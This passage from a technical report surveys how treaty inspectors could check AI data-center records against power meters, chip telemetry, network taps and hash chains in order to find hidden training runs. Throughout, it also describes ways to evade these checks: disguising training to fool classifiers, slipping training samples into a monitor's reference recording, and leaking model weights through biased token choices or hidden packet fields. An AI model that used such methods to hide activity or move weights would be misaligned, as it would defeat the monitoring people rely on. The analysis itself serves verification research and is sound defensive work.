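Supercomputer engineers already make this kind of prediction. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024) describes a simulator of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The simulator uses each job's number of machines, running time and chip utilization to calculate the total power the machines draw. It then adds the power for network switches and cooling pumps, and allows for the roughly 6 percent of power that Frontier loses in converting the current. By the paper's component figures, each machine in Frontier draws about 630 watts when idle and 2,700 at full load. *Trace Replay Simulation of MIT SuperCloud for Studying Optimal Sustainability Policies* (2025) names six other supercomputers that engineers have modelled with the same software.

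An inspector could not copy the Frontier method exactly. Frontier's telemetry did not include utilization, so the engineers inferred it from measured power. An inspector testing records against measured power needs to predict the power from another source, such as a trial run on the same machines.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a server with H100 chips draws about 1 kilowatt per GPU under load. Suppose this holds at the example site and an idle accelerator draws 0.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server. If the September records show 64.8 million GPU-hours of jobs and 7.2 million idle, the machines should have used

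64.8 million × 1 + 7.2 million × 0.3 ≈ 67 million kilowatt-hours.

Suppose the operator deleted the entry for the forbidden run, so that its 720,000 GPU-hours count as idle. The run used about 500,000 kilowatt-hours more than idle machines would have, which is 0.75 percent of the site's total. The inspector would not notice this in a site-wide comparison. If busy accelerators drew 1.01 kilowatts instead of the assumed 1, the estimate would already be off by 650,000 kilowatt-hours. Cooling adds more uncertainty, since Parshall's range for small installations is 30 to 110 percent of what the servers draw.

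The run is much easier to find with a meter on the 125 machines that ran it. Together they would have drawn 300 kilowatts if idle, but the meter would show about 1,000 kilowatts for a month. The same comparison would expose machines the operator listed as out of service, or a job entry cut from 1,000 accelerators to 100. It would not expose a run the operator described as a chatbot or charged to a tenant's account, because the records would contain a job that explains the energy.

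The inspector should compare the timing as well as the totals. When a job starts on 1,000 idle accelerators, their power draw should jump by roughly 700 kilowatts. Meters often measure such changes more accurately than absolute levels. Parshall found that two meters on either side of a transformer at Caltech agreed to within about 0.02 percent of the load, 25 times better than their rated accuracy.

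Some differences will have innocent causes, such as full-load tests after a repair. A software update can also raise the power that idle chips draw. If so, idle power should have risen on every machine that received the update.

### Meters from the grid to the chip

A meter close to the machines is best for finding a hidden run, but that is also where the operator has the most control. The table lists the choices.

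| Meter | Who controls it | How finely old readings survive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter for the whole site | Electricity supplier | Every 15 minutes or every hour on American smart meters | A small run disappears in the site's total |
| Hall meter | Operator, unless inspectors install their own | Each site decides | May include cooling and other equipment |
| Rack or server meter | Operator, unless inspectors install their own | Each site decides; every 15 seconds in Frontier's telemetry | A large site needs thousands |
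| Sensor on the chip | Software run by the operator, or by a tenant who rents the whole machine | Each site decides | Whoever controls the software can change the readings |

A few standard meters can cover an entire data center, but Baker and colleagues explain that this adds error because the inspector must subtract the power that cooling, network equipment and ordinary processors use. To meter each accelerator separately, engineers might have to redesign the server so that a device fits between the chip and its power supply. A sealed meter on each server's power supply is probably a reasonable compromise.

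Inspectors can also check meters at different levels against one another, because the power entering a hall must equal the power its equipment uses, apart from small losses. Suppose the example site has ten halls with 10,000 accelerators each. If the operator subtracted 700 kilowatts from one hall's rack readings to hide the September run, their total would be about 7 percent below the hall meter's reading. A common class of billing meter is accurate to 0.5 percent, so the gap would be obvious. To remove it, the operator would have to change the hall readings too, but those must add up to what the supplier billed. Parshall suggests that grid meters combined with power monitoring inside declared sites could tightly limit hidden computing there, but leaves the calculation to future work.

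An operator could bypass the meters with a hidden power cable or an unmetered backup generator. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors search for both and compare the metered power with the site's cooling equipment and heat output. If a site generates its own electricity, the inspector also needs meters on the generators, because the supplier's bill covers only part of the power.

### How much computation the same energy can hide

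Even when measured energy perfectly matches the job records, busy machines could have done undeclared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much. This is possible because the energy used per operation varies. On an NVIDIA A100, it ranged from 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on values chosen to use a lot of energy. Two programs could therefore produce the same power reading even if one performs about 25 times as many operations as the other.

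The number format has the largest effect, changing the energy a computation uses by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied change it by a factor of nearly two, and the data's location in memory changes it by only 4 percent in these tests. The operator can also change the chip's clock speed and voltage. Kimpson and colleagues could not control these settings on their machines, but estimate from chip physics that the settings add a factor of about 1.5.

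A cheat can exploit this by doing the declared work with values that cost little energy. The inspector has to allow for an honest operator whose values were expensive, so the cheat can spend the energy saved on hidden work. Two limits apply, one set by energy and one by time:

energy limit = h × (r_max − r_min) ÷ r_hidden + b

time limit = (1 − h) × s

The hidden work cannot exceed the smaller of the two limits. Both are fractions of what the chip could compute in the declared format over the same period.

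| Term | Meaning | Value on the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses | 0.42 in the worst case |
| r_max and r_min | Highest and lowest energy of a declared 16-bit operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| r_hidden | Lowest energy of a hidden operation, here in 8-bit format | 0.51 picojoules |
| b | Hidden work that could fit within the 41-watt uncertainty about the chip's power apart from arithmetic | 0.26 |
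| s | Peak speed in the hidden format divided by peak speed in the declared one | 2 |

More declared work gives a cheat more energy to hide behind but less time on the chip. The worst case is where the two limits meet:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16, and (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16.

The result can exceed 1 because it is measured against the chip's capacity in 16-bit operations, and an A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast. The declared work takes at least 42 percent of the time, which leaves at most 58 percent. In that time, the chip could do up to 1.16 times as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period.

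The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit because it assumes the cheat gets the most favourable value of every term at once. To test what a cheat could achieve in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of ten-second tests. In the honest test, the chip did declared work on values that take more energy to process, then sat idle. In the dishonest test, it did the same number of operations on values that take less energy, then filled the spare time with undeclared 8-bit work until its energy use matched the honest test. An inspector who allowed for normal variation between honest tests would have accepted the dishonest one, although it hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

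### What it takes to lower the bound

The limit of 1.16 assumes that the declared work ran and that the inspector has confirmed the number format it used. Each row of the next table adds a condition to those above it.

| Added condition | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| Declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| Inspector reruns the declared work, knowing the original clock speed and memory use | 0.34 |
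| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two test programs | 0.071 |
| Chip had a program and its data loaded throughout | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work shows how much energy it should have used, which removes most of an operator's room to cheat. But the inspector must know the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues report that no method of observing it from outside is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays close to 1. The figure of 0.34 also depends on the inspector's and operator's hardware differing by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. Four A100s of the same model agreed that closely, but nobody measured the gap between different kinds of chip.

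The third row gives the largest improvement, but it is an assumption about the hidden work, which the inspector cannot observe. The operations that use the least energy multiply zeros and are useless for training. Kimpson and colleagues instead measured two versions of one layer from a real language model, running on real text, and found that they used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. They do not claim that all useful work uses that much. If the hidden work is in 16-bit format, the limit in the first row falls from 1.16 to 0.66. Assuming 16-bit seemed reasonable for training on an A100, but developers can train in 8-bit formats on newer chips, as the SAKURAONE benchmark did.

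The last condition narrows the uncertainty about the chip's other power, because a chip with a program loaded always draws more than one that has just been switched on.

Even 0.059 of peak capacity is a lot of computation. At the example site, where jobs reach 40 percent of peak, it would equal about 15 percent of the useful work. In September that would be 1.5 × 10^25 operations, enough for 15 runs at the draft treaty's limit. This is only an illustration, since Kimpson and colleagues tested single A100s and offer no formula for a whole facility. They also took their energy figures from the chip's own counter. An external meter would include cooling and conversion losses, which would raise the 0.059 limit.

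Job records help most with chips that they list as idle, because the energy check is much more reliable for those chips than for ones listed as busy. With no declared work, h is zero and only the last term of the energy limit remains. Hidden operations could then use up to 0.26 of capacity at the lowest energy per operation, or about 0.05 at the energy per operation of the language-model layer.

### Recognizing training by its pattern

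The energy calculation leaves out moment-to-moment changes in power, which can reveal what kind of program is running. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Copos and Peisert used power to identify programs on high-performance computers. But Kimpson points out in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) that such studies assumed the operator was not trying to hide anything. Several researchers tested disguised training in 2026.

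Training is recognizable because it involves more steps than inference. In both, the model processes data to produce an output. In training, the chip then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Working backwards takes about twice as much computation as producing the output.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second on nine GPU models and trained a classifier that separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognize them. In the last round, they designed the disguises using knowledge of how the classifier worked. The classifier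 detected between 43 and 87 percent of training hidden by disguises from that round that it had not seen before.

These results hold only if nobody can alter the readings. A cloud provider could use the method on tenants who do not control the underlying system. An operator, or a tenant who rents whole machines, could feed the classifier readings recorded during permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that chips would need protected circuits to take and sign the readings.

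Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 so they would not have to rely on the chip's own reports. The probe measured the current ten million times a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

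Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways to disguise training. The one that was hardest to detect combined long stretches of ordinary inference with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A classifier trained on the other three disguises caught this one 48 to 88 percent of the time. Detection rose to at least 98 percent when they added a rule based on the brief dip in power during each weight update.

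Without disguises, the two classifiers were about equally accurate, although one used ten million times as many readings per second. The external probe's main benefits are that the operator's software cannot forge its readings and that it can pick up details such as the dip. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a 30-day run would take between 42 and 98 days. The most effective disguise used LoRA, which changes so few weights that it is of limited use to a developer who wants to train a large model from scratch.

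### Learning only what the operator declared

Kimpson's different approach needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the chip's current while it does its declared work, and a program trained on these recordings raises an alarm when the current looks different. Kimpson tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was inference with a small language model, plus idle time.

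On the test day, Kimpson hid training periods of five seconds to four minutes inside the inference. The monitor detected all 188 periods that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time. Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the monitor or include the diluted LoRA that had defeated the earlier classifiers.

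The method depends on a good reference recording, which has two parts. The monitor learns the declared work from one part and uses the other to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle time out of both parts, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time on the test day, which an inspector would notice at once.

A corrupted reference is more dangerous because the failure can go unnoticed. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the threshold. In the hardest test, where training and inference shared the chip freely, the monitor then missed all the training, and it raised no extra alarms on declared work. An operator would need to slip only 90 seconds of training into about half an hour of recording. Testing the monitor with ordinary, undisguised training would not reveal the problem, because the monitor still flagged it. Inspectors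 therefore have to supervise the recording, and their test cases should include training that closely resembles the declared work.

An alarm means only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. The monitor also flagged scientific computing and a training program that discarded its results. Inspectors could use job records to determine which declared work to expect on each chip each hour, but every kind of work would need a reference. When the reference came from a single short session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same inference work on other days.

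Classifiers trained elsewhere also have trouble with unfamiliar work. Kimpson ran the new recordings through two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one trained to resist disguises labelled all of the prompt-reading stage of inference as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 percent of the time, but missed all of the hidden training that was hardest to detect.

### Training seen from the facility's meter

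Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive at a site with 100,000 chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask whether a single meter for the whole facility could detect training instead. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step, about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls regularly. The timing of this cycle drifts when one chip slows down, so Kimpson and colleagues track it with a method borrowed from searches for gravitational waves.

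In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

Varying the amount of work between exchanges was the best disguise. It hid training in up to 73 percent of the recordings, but the method still caught 87 percent of runs disguised this way over a full day. It did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same work. In a test on a very small model, the developer needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

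A battery between the chips and the meter could completely smooth out the rhythm in the power draw, and some operators may install one to protect the grid. The inspector could then meter the battery, which would have to charge and discharge in the same rhythm. Large batches of inference can also cause false alarms, because they can repeat just as regularly.

All of these results come from simulated power, since Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility. In their standard case, the main training run accounted for 90 percent of the AI computing power behind the meter, and they tested shares down to 20 percent. The September run would be 1 percent of the example site, so there is no evidence that one meter for the whole site could detect it. Meters on each hall would raise its share to about 10 percent, still below the tested range.

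### Kind of work and amount of work

The pattern of a chip's power use over time can show what kind of program is running, and researchers have used it to recognize training with more than 95 percent accuracy. Total energy puts an upper limit on the number of operations, but the researchers found that this limit may leave room for more hidden work than the chip's whole declared capacity. Inspectors may therefore be able to recognize training from power data without being able to tell how much computation was done.

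The agreement determines whether an inspector needs to know only the kind of work a facility did or also the amount. If the facility may only serve customers, the kind of work is sufficient, so a reliable detector of training in power data would be enough. If the agreement limits each training run to 10^24 FLOP, the inspector also needs to know how much computation the run used. If a detector found training on 125 machines throughout September, the power data would show that those GPU-hours went to training, and the inspector could estimate the run's size from them in the usual way.

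The two methods might also work better together than either alone. In the matched-energy test, the chip switched from declared 16-bit work to hidden 8-bit work, and a detailed recording might well show that change. Kimpson and colleagues looked only at total energy, so they did not test this.

### What an inspector finds afterwards

Most of the detection methods need more frequent readings than an inspector will find in an archive. A 15-minute utility reading averages over about 900 cycles of a typical training run, so it doesn't show them. Even Frontier's 15-second telemetry is too coarse for the facility method. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked with one reading a second from each chip, but it may be less accurate at a site that kept fewer readings.

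Storage explains only part of this. The table estimates how much uncompressed data the example site produces in a 30-day month, assuming two bytes for each reading of electrical current and four for every other reading.

| Readings | Rate | Data per month |
|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | One every 15 minutes | 12 kilobytes |
| Facility power | 10 per second | 0.1 gigabytes |
| Nine readings from each chip | One per second | 9 terabytes |
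| Current at each chip, as Kimpson recorded it | 200,000 per second | 100,000 terabytes |
| Current at each chip, as Gargiulo and Kulp recorded it | 10 million per second | 5 million terabytes |

A site could easily keep the facility and chip readings for a year. The recordings of electrical current are far too large to keep that long, so a device beside the machines would have to analyze them immediately and keep only the alarms and short samples. Inspectors would need to install and seal the device before the period they wanted to check.

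On a first visit to an ordinary site, the inspector would have the supplier's readings and whatever the operator's monitoring system had saved. These readings could reveal a large block of machines drawing full power while the records listed them as idle, if the site had kept rack readings and the operator had not altered them. They could not show whether a recorded job was training or inference.

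## Checking records against network traffic and storage

Network traffic can often show whether a job was training or inference, because accelerators that train a large model together exchange far more data than accelerators that serve customers. Ordinary network equipment counts this data but saves little else about it, and the operator usually controls the counts. Researchers have therefore designed taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic on a cable. Inspectors would install them in advance.

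### Links inside the cluster and links to the outside

A large cluster has at least two networks. One connects the accelerators to each other and carries what engineers call "east-west" traffic. The other connects the cluster to the outside world and carries "north-south" traffic, such as customers' requests, login sessions and downloaded files. Many clusters also have a separate storage network, though some merge it with the others, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

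*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies the links among accelerators as an important place to verify training, because the most advanced models need very fast links. During a large training run, many copies of the model work on different parts of the data. At the end of each step, every copy has a gradient, a list of how each weight should change. The copies must average their gradients before the next step can start. Copies that serve customers don't need this exchange because they don't compute gradients.

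Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient for one step takes up

671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 terabytes.

If a training step lasts ten seconds, each copy of the model sends about 134 gigabytes per second and receives as much. A group of 72 accelerators serving the same model to customers needs about 1.4 megabytes per second for the text, roughly 100,000 times less.

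Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured traffic between two machines with two A100 chips each. Training traffic averaged 1 to 3 gigabytes per second over five-minute periods, compared with about 10 kilobytes per second for answering text questions. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes per second. Loading a model onto the chips caused a brief spike that could look like training, but that data flows in only one direction.

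The forbidden September run would have left large totals. Suppose its 1,000 accelerators trained a model with 100 billion parameters on four million tokens per step, with each copy spread over five machines. A step would then take six seconds, and each machine would send its fifth of a 200-gigabyte gradient:

40 gigabytes × 432,000 steps ≈ 17 petabytes per machine in 30 days.

The true total would probably be higher. Common ways of averaging gradients send nearly twice as much, and in the method that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, the machines also exchange the weights. Reading the training data adds very little. The whole run would use about 1.7 trillion tokens, or 7 terabytes at four bytes per token, as much as one machine sends in gradients in 17 minutes.

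Heavy traffic at a single machine does not prove that it was training, because a large model may need several machines to answer one question. Cankaya cites DeepSeek's setup, in which groups of 4 machines read prompts and groups of 18 write the answers, with a lot of data exchanged within each group. An inspector therefore needs to know which machines communicated with each other. In September, all 125 machines would have exchanged gradients at every step, whereas separate copies of a chatbot would have had little reason to communicate.

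### What ordinary equipment keeps

| Record | What it shows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Counters on switches and network cards | Total bytes through each port | Running total until a reset; history only if a monitoring program saves it |
| Flow records | Which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much | Each site decides |
| Storage access logs | Which account read or wrote which file, and when | Each site decides; many systems log nothing until the operator turns logging on |
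| Checkpoint files | Size, owner and time of last change | Until someone deletes them |

A counter's running total does not show when the traffic occurred. Sarbakysh and Moskvin saved readings every 15 seconds in Prometheus, a widely used monitoring database that deletes readings after 15 days by default. At a site with that setting, an inspector who came every three months would find only the last two weeks of readings. Keeping them longer would take little storage. Readings of the bytes sent and received by each accelerator at the example site, taken every 15 seconds, would fill about 280 gigabytes a month.

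Flow records are useful because they identify both ends of an exchange. Operators usually collect them on outside links, for security and billing, and less often on links between accelerators. Many switches sample only one packet in several thousand, which is enough to reveal a month of gradient exchange but could miss a short transfer.

Organizations rarely keep complete copies of network traffic for long. Cankaya notes in his working draft on verification that a US policy required civilian federal agencies to keep such copies for 72 hours, and only at the highest of its four logging levels. The government replaced that policy in May 2026.

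Checkpoints are the most informative files in storage. At about 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of the September model would take 1.4 terabytes, so an inspector who found one could estimate the model's size from the checkpoint's size, without opening it. A run that saved every half hour would write 1,440 checkpoints, or 2 petabytes. Teams normally delete all but a few, though the storage system's graphs may still show used space rising and falling in steps of 1.4 terabytes.

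Backups and data processing also write large files on a schedule. Checkpoint writes, however, stop when the job stops, and the job reads the latest checkpoint when it restarts. A chatbot reads its 200 gigabytes of weights when it starts and then writes little besides text.

### Matching a job to its traffic

An inspector can use the site's cabling plan to convert a job's list of machines into a list of switch ports. The table shows what the inspector should find for the hypothetical job 481207, which lost machine gpu0187 on its seventh day.

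| Time | Job record | Traffic among accelerators | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3, 02:14 | Starts on 128 machines | Heavy exchange begins on their ports within minutes | Machines read the program and data |
| March 3 to 9 | Running | Steady exchange among all 128 | Writes of equal size at regular intervals |
| March 9, 11:14 | gpu0187 fails | Exchange stops on all 128 | Writes stop |
| March 9, 11:20 | Restarts with gpu0257 | Exchange resumes, with gpu0257 in place of gpu0187 | Machines read the last checkpoint |
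| March 20, 05:20 | Ends | Exchange stops | Last checkpoint, perhaps followed by a smaller file of finished weights |

The inspector would then compare the volume of network traffic with the number of steps in the training log. If the log lists 100,000 steps but the ports carried enough data for 200,000, the machines may have trained something else under the same job entry. The method used to average gradients can also double the traffic by itself, so the inspector has to learn which method the program used before drawing that conclusion.

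Traffic volume is a poor measure of how much computation a run used. A copy of the model sends the same 200 gigabytes whether a step covers four million tokens or eight million, although the larger step takes twice as many operations. The inspector can use the volume to check the number of steps and the size of the model, but needs the token count from the program's log or the GPU-hours from the job record to estimate the computation.

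The same comparison could expose the forbidden September run. If the operator had deleted the run's job entry, flow records would show 125 machines sending 17 petabytes each while the scheduler listed them as idle. If the operator had described the run as a chatbot, flow records would show all 125 machines exchanging data every six seconds, which would not fit that description.

These checks depend on the counters and logs being genuine, and the operator usually controls them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own software monitor "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the operator's machines. Each cable has a counter at both ends, so a forger must change two records for every link, but inside a cluster the operator owns both. On outside links, the telecommunications company at the far end has its own counters. These help check how much data left the building, but the gradients in a single-site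 training run never cross those links.

### A tap on the outside links

Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway device through which all traffic between a cluster and the outside must pass. It would sit just inside the point where the operator decrypts incoming data. It would compute a hash of each group of packets, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data for as long as the agreement required.

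Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The hashes travel along an optical fiber, and a simple glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The operator can recompute the hashes from its own data to confirm that the device sent nothing else.

The gateway must also remove hidden messages. An operator could send one secret bit by using port 5000 for a connection instead of 5001, or by delaying a packet slightly. The gateway would overwrite fields such as the port number with random numbers that both sides helped to generate, and release packets on a fixed schedule.

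In Cankaya's working draft, the operator would keep a manifest listing which hashes belong to which piece of work. At any later date, the inspector could pick some hashes at random and require the operator to feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers. These would check the data against the hashes, rerun the declared model on the same questions, and compare the answers. They would also check whether the work was allowed, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.

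The draft places those computers inside the operator's building so that no confidential data has to leave it. There would be at least three separate systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. They would release a result only if all of them agreed. Usually the result would list only the hashes that passed.

An operator that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, the inspectors would investigate the difference like any other anomaly. The operator would also have to record its software versions and how many questions each chip processed at once to make exact reruns possible.

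Nobody has yet built the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits per second. In their worst-case estimate, a facility with 100,000 accelerators would send about 320,000 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They expect dedicated hardware to handle that rate, since other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100,000 megabits per second. Stock exchanges use similar recording equipment, including 60 devices at the German exchange in Frankfurt. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have also prototyped physical taps for AI clusters. These precedents suggest that the individual parts are feasible, but nobody has tested whether the combined device would withstand a determined government. Cankaya and colleagues ask for specialists to attack it.

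### Training that stays in the building

A tap on the outside links would have recorded almost nothing of the September run while it was in progress, because the training data could have arrived months earlier and the gradients stayed among the 125 machines. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device, which is meant to stop the results from leaving, does not directly prevent hidden work.

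The weights of the finished September model would take up 200 gigabytes, far too much to send through most hidden channels. Researchers have leaked data from memory chips by radio at about 1,000 bits per second over three meters, and at that rate sending the weights would take around 50 years. Someone could carry them out on a disk instead, so the design also needs guards and searches.

An operator could smuggle data out much faster in the answers to customers. Language models choose each word partly at random, and the operator could bias these choices to encode a hidden message. Rerunning the answers removes most of this freedom, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain because of rounding differences. If the example site produced 2,000 tokens per second on every accelerator, the operator could send out 20 megabits per second, enough to transfer the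 weights in about 22 hours. This worst case assumes that the whole site is serving customers and that the operator controls every answer. Exact reruns would close the channel, and Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has published software that makes its model's output exactly repeatable.

The operator might not need to move the model. It could use the model inside the building to write code or design experiments and send out only the conclusions, which may be a few pages of text. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore combine the gateway with compute accounting. If enough random reruns succeed, the declared work should leave too little chip time for anything else. Like other compute accounting, this depends on how well the inspector can judge the operator's efficiency.

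### Taps among the accelerators

Monitoring the internal links would address the problem more directly, but they carry far more data. In Cankaya's comparison, a standard unit of 256 H100-class accelerators answering customers at full load produces less than 1 gigabit per second of outside traffic, while the links connecting it to other units can carry about 200,000 gigabits per second.

Inspectors cannot store all of the network traffic, so Cankaya proposes sampling it. A glass splitter on every fiber would divert a little of the light, and an optical switch would send the light from one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. Recording 0.01 percent of the traffic would still capture pieces of gradients. Each piece is effectively unique, so the inspector could repeat part of the declared training run and check whether it produces the same numbers. Because the operator could not predict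 which link the switch would pick, it would have to keep hidden work off every link.

The splitters work only on glass fiber, and the fastest connections inside a rack are often copper. According to Cankaya, tapping copper would require new hardware, probably with the chip vendors' help, and at least a year of preparation. Without that hardware, the taps would miss a run that fits inside one copper-wired rack. NVIDIA plans a rack with 576 accelerators, which would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 50 days at the example site's rate per chip. Google connects more than 9,000 of its TPUs in a single group, which would reach the limit in just over three days at the same rate.

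Taps on the storage network could catch part of what other taps miss by showing when machines load models and save checkpoints. Cankaya thinks recording hashes of all storage traffic is feasible. However, these taps would not reveal undeclared use of a model that the operator had already loaded legitimately.

Monitoring a training run may therefore require a much larger boundary than monitoring a chatbot. In his working draft, Cankaya suggests that taps could surround a few hundred accelerators used for inference, because the heavy traffic stays within that group. For training, the boundary might have to include the whole cluster.

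### Cost, encryption and secrecy

Cost is a weak objection to monitoring outside links. Cankaya estimates $885,000 in materials for a data center with 200,000 accelerators, even if outside traffic is 100 times what customers' answers require. That is about 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 cost. Taps on the storage network would add roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percent, and taps on the links among accelerators would add roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent. None of these figures includes guards or cabling inspections, and Cankaya had no measurements of traffic on a large AI facility's outside links.

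Supply could be a bigger obstacle than price. The sampling design needs one optical switch for every 256 accelerators, or about 390 at the example site. Cankaya puts the world's stock at the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips. Covering all of them would take almost 59,000 switches, and manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023. Diverting light also weakens the signal, which would make some connections fail more often. Cankaya would start with outside links and add the others over months or years.

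Encryption does not affect traffic counters, because it leaves the volume of traffic visible. It can hinder taps that fingerprint content, but Cankaya says that data inside a facility is often already decrypted, and that operators can otherwise save the keys and supply them later. Operators cannot do this with chips that hide the keys even from them, a feature that NVIDIA is extending to more of its equipment. An agreement might have to forbid that feature on tapped links, which would remove a protection that some tenants pay for.

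Storing the data is affordable but raises privacy problems. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 accelerators would fill 1,260 petabytes, on disks costing about €22.5 million. They consider this estimate pessimistic because most of the data is repetitive packaging around each word and would compress well. But the operator would be keeping a year of its customers' conversations, including those it has promised by contract to delete. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the law on this will vary from case to case.

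Hashes can also leak secrets if they cover too little text. A typical language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a standard packet containing one token, an inspector could compute all 200,000 hashes in advance and read every answer by looking up its hashes. To make guessing impractical, Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or computing each hash over about 100 packets.

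### Work that communicates little

Developers can also greatly reduce communication during training with a method called DiLoCo, in which each copy of the model trains alone for hundreds of steps before the copies synchronize. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had the copies synchronize every 500 steps, total traffic between their two machines fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The training was still easy to detect, because each synchronization caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, thousands of times the traffic of a text chatbot.

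Sarbakysh and Moskvin mainly propose capping the traffic between machines, for example at 1 megabyte per second, instead of only recording it. If the cap applied to each copy of the September model, one 200-gigabyte synchronization would take more than two days, and the 30-day run would last over five years even with DiLoCo. If the cap applied to each of the five machines that together hold a copy, the run would take about 14 months, so an agreement would have to specify where the cap applies. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that better methods may eventually work within any such limit.

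Combining existing methods might already be enough for some kinds of training. With LoRA, the added weights might be only 0.1 percent of the model's size, so copies of the September model would exchange 200 megabytes at a time. If they exchanged weights every 500 steps and spread each transfer across those steps, traffic would average about 67 kilobytes per second, less than image generation produces. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this combination.

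Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap because it is a standard part of training. In the earlier example with 100 accelerators, 70 produced practice attempts and 30 updated the weights. If those 30 held a single copy of the model, there would be no other copy to average gradients with. The main traffic would be new weights going out to the other 70, which would look like loading a model to serve customers, except that it would repeat after each update. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that weights could pass through a server the inspector trusts before they reach the accelerators. That server would receive a slightly different model each time, which would show that training was under way.

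## Keeping records from being rewritten later

Job logs, meter readings and traffic counts mostly end up as files on the operator's computers, where an administrator can edit them in the months before an inspection. Cryptography can reveal such edits, though not prevent them, if the operator hands over a small amount of data beforehand. The basic methods date from the 1990s and run on ordinary computers. They protect only what the operator chose to record, so researchers have also designed records that the chips would produce themselves.

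### Four records in a chain

An operator can fingerprint job records with hashes, as a network tap would fingerprint traffic. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash from a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash.

In a hash chain, the operator hashes each new record together with the previous hash:

hash n = H(hash n−1, record n).

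The table shows four invented job records, with the hashes shortened to four characters. The second job is the forbidden September run. In the last column, the operator has gone back and changed that job's accelerator count from 1,000 to 100.

| Job | Accelerators | Hours | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 12 | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| B | 1,000 | 720 | c07e | 1b66 |
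| C | 8 | 2 | 51d4 | 9ac3 |
| D | 256 | 30 | e8b2 | 704d |

The edit changes the hash for job B and every hash after it. The operator can recompute them all in a fraction of a second, so the chain is useless if only the operator has it. But if the inspectors received the hash e8b2 (called a commitment) on the day job D ended, they can recompute the chain from the records they are shown, get 704d instead, and know that someone changed at least one record.

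To check one record against a chain, the inspector has to work through everything that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of the four records on their own, then

ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d), and root = H(ab, cd).

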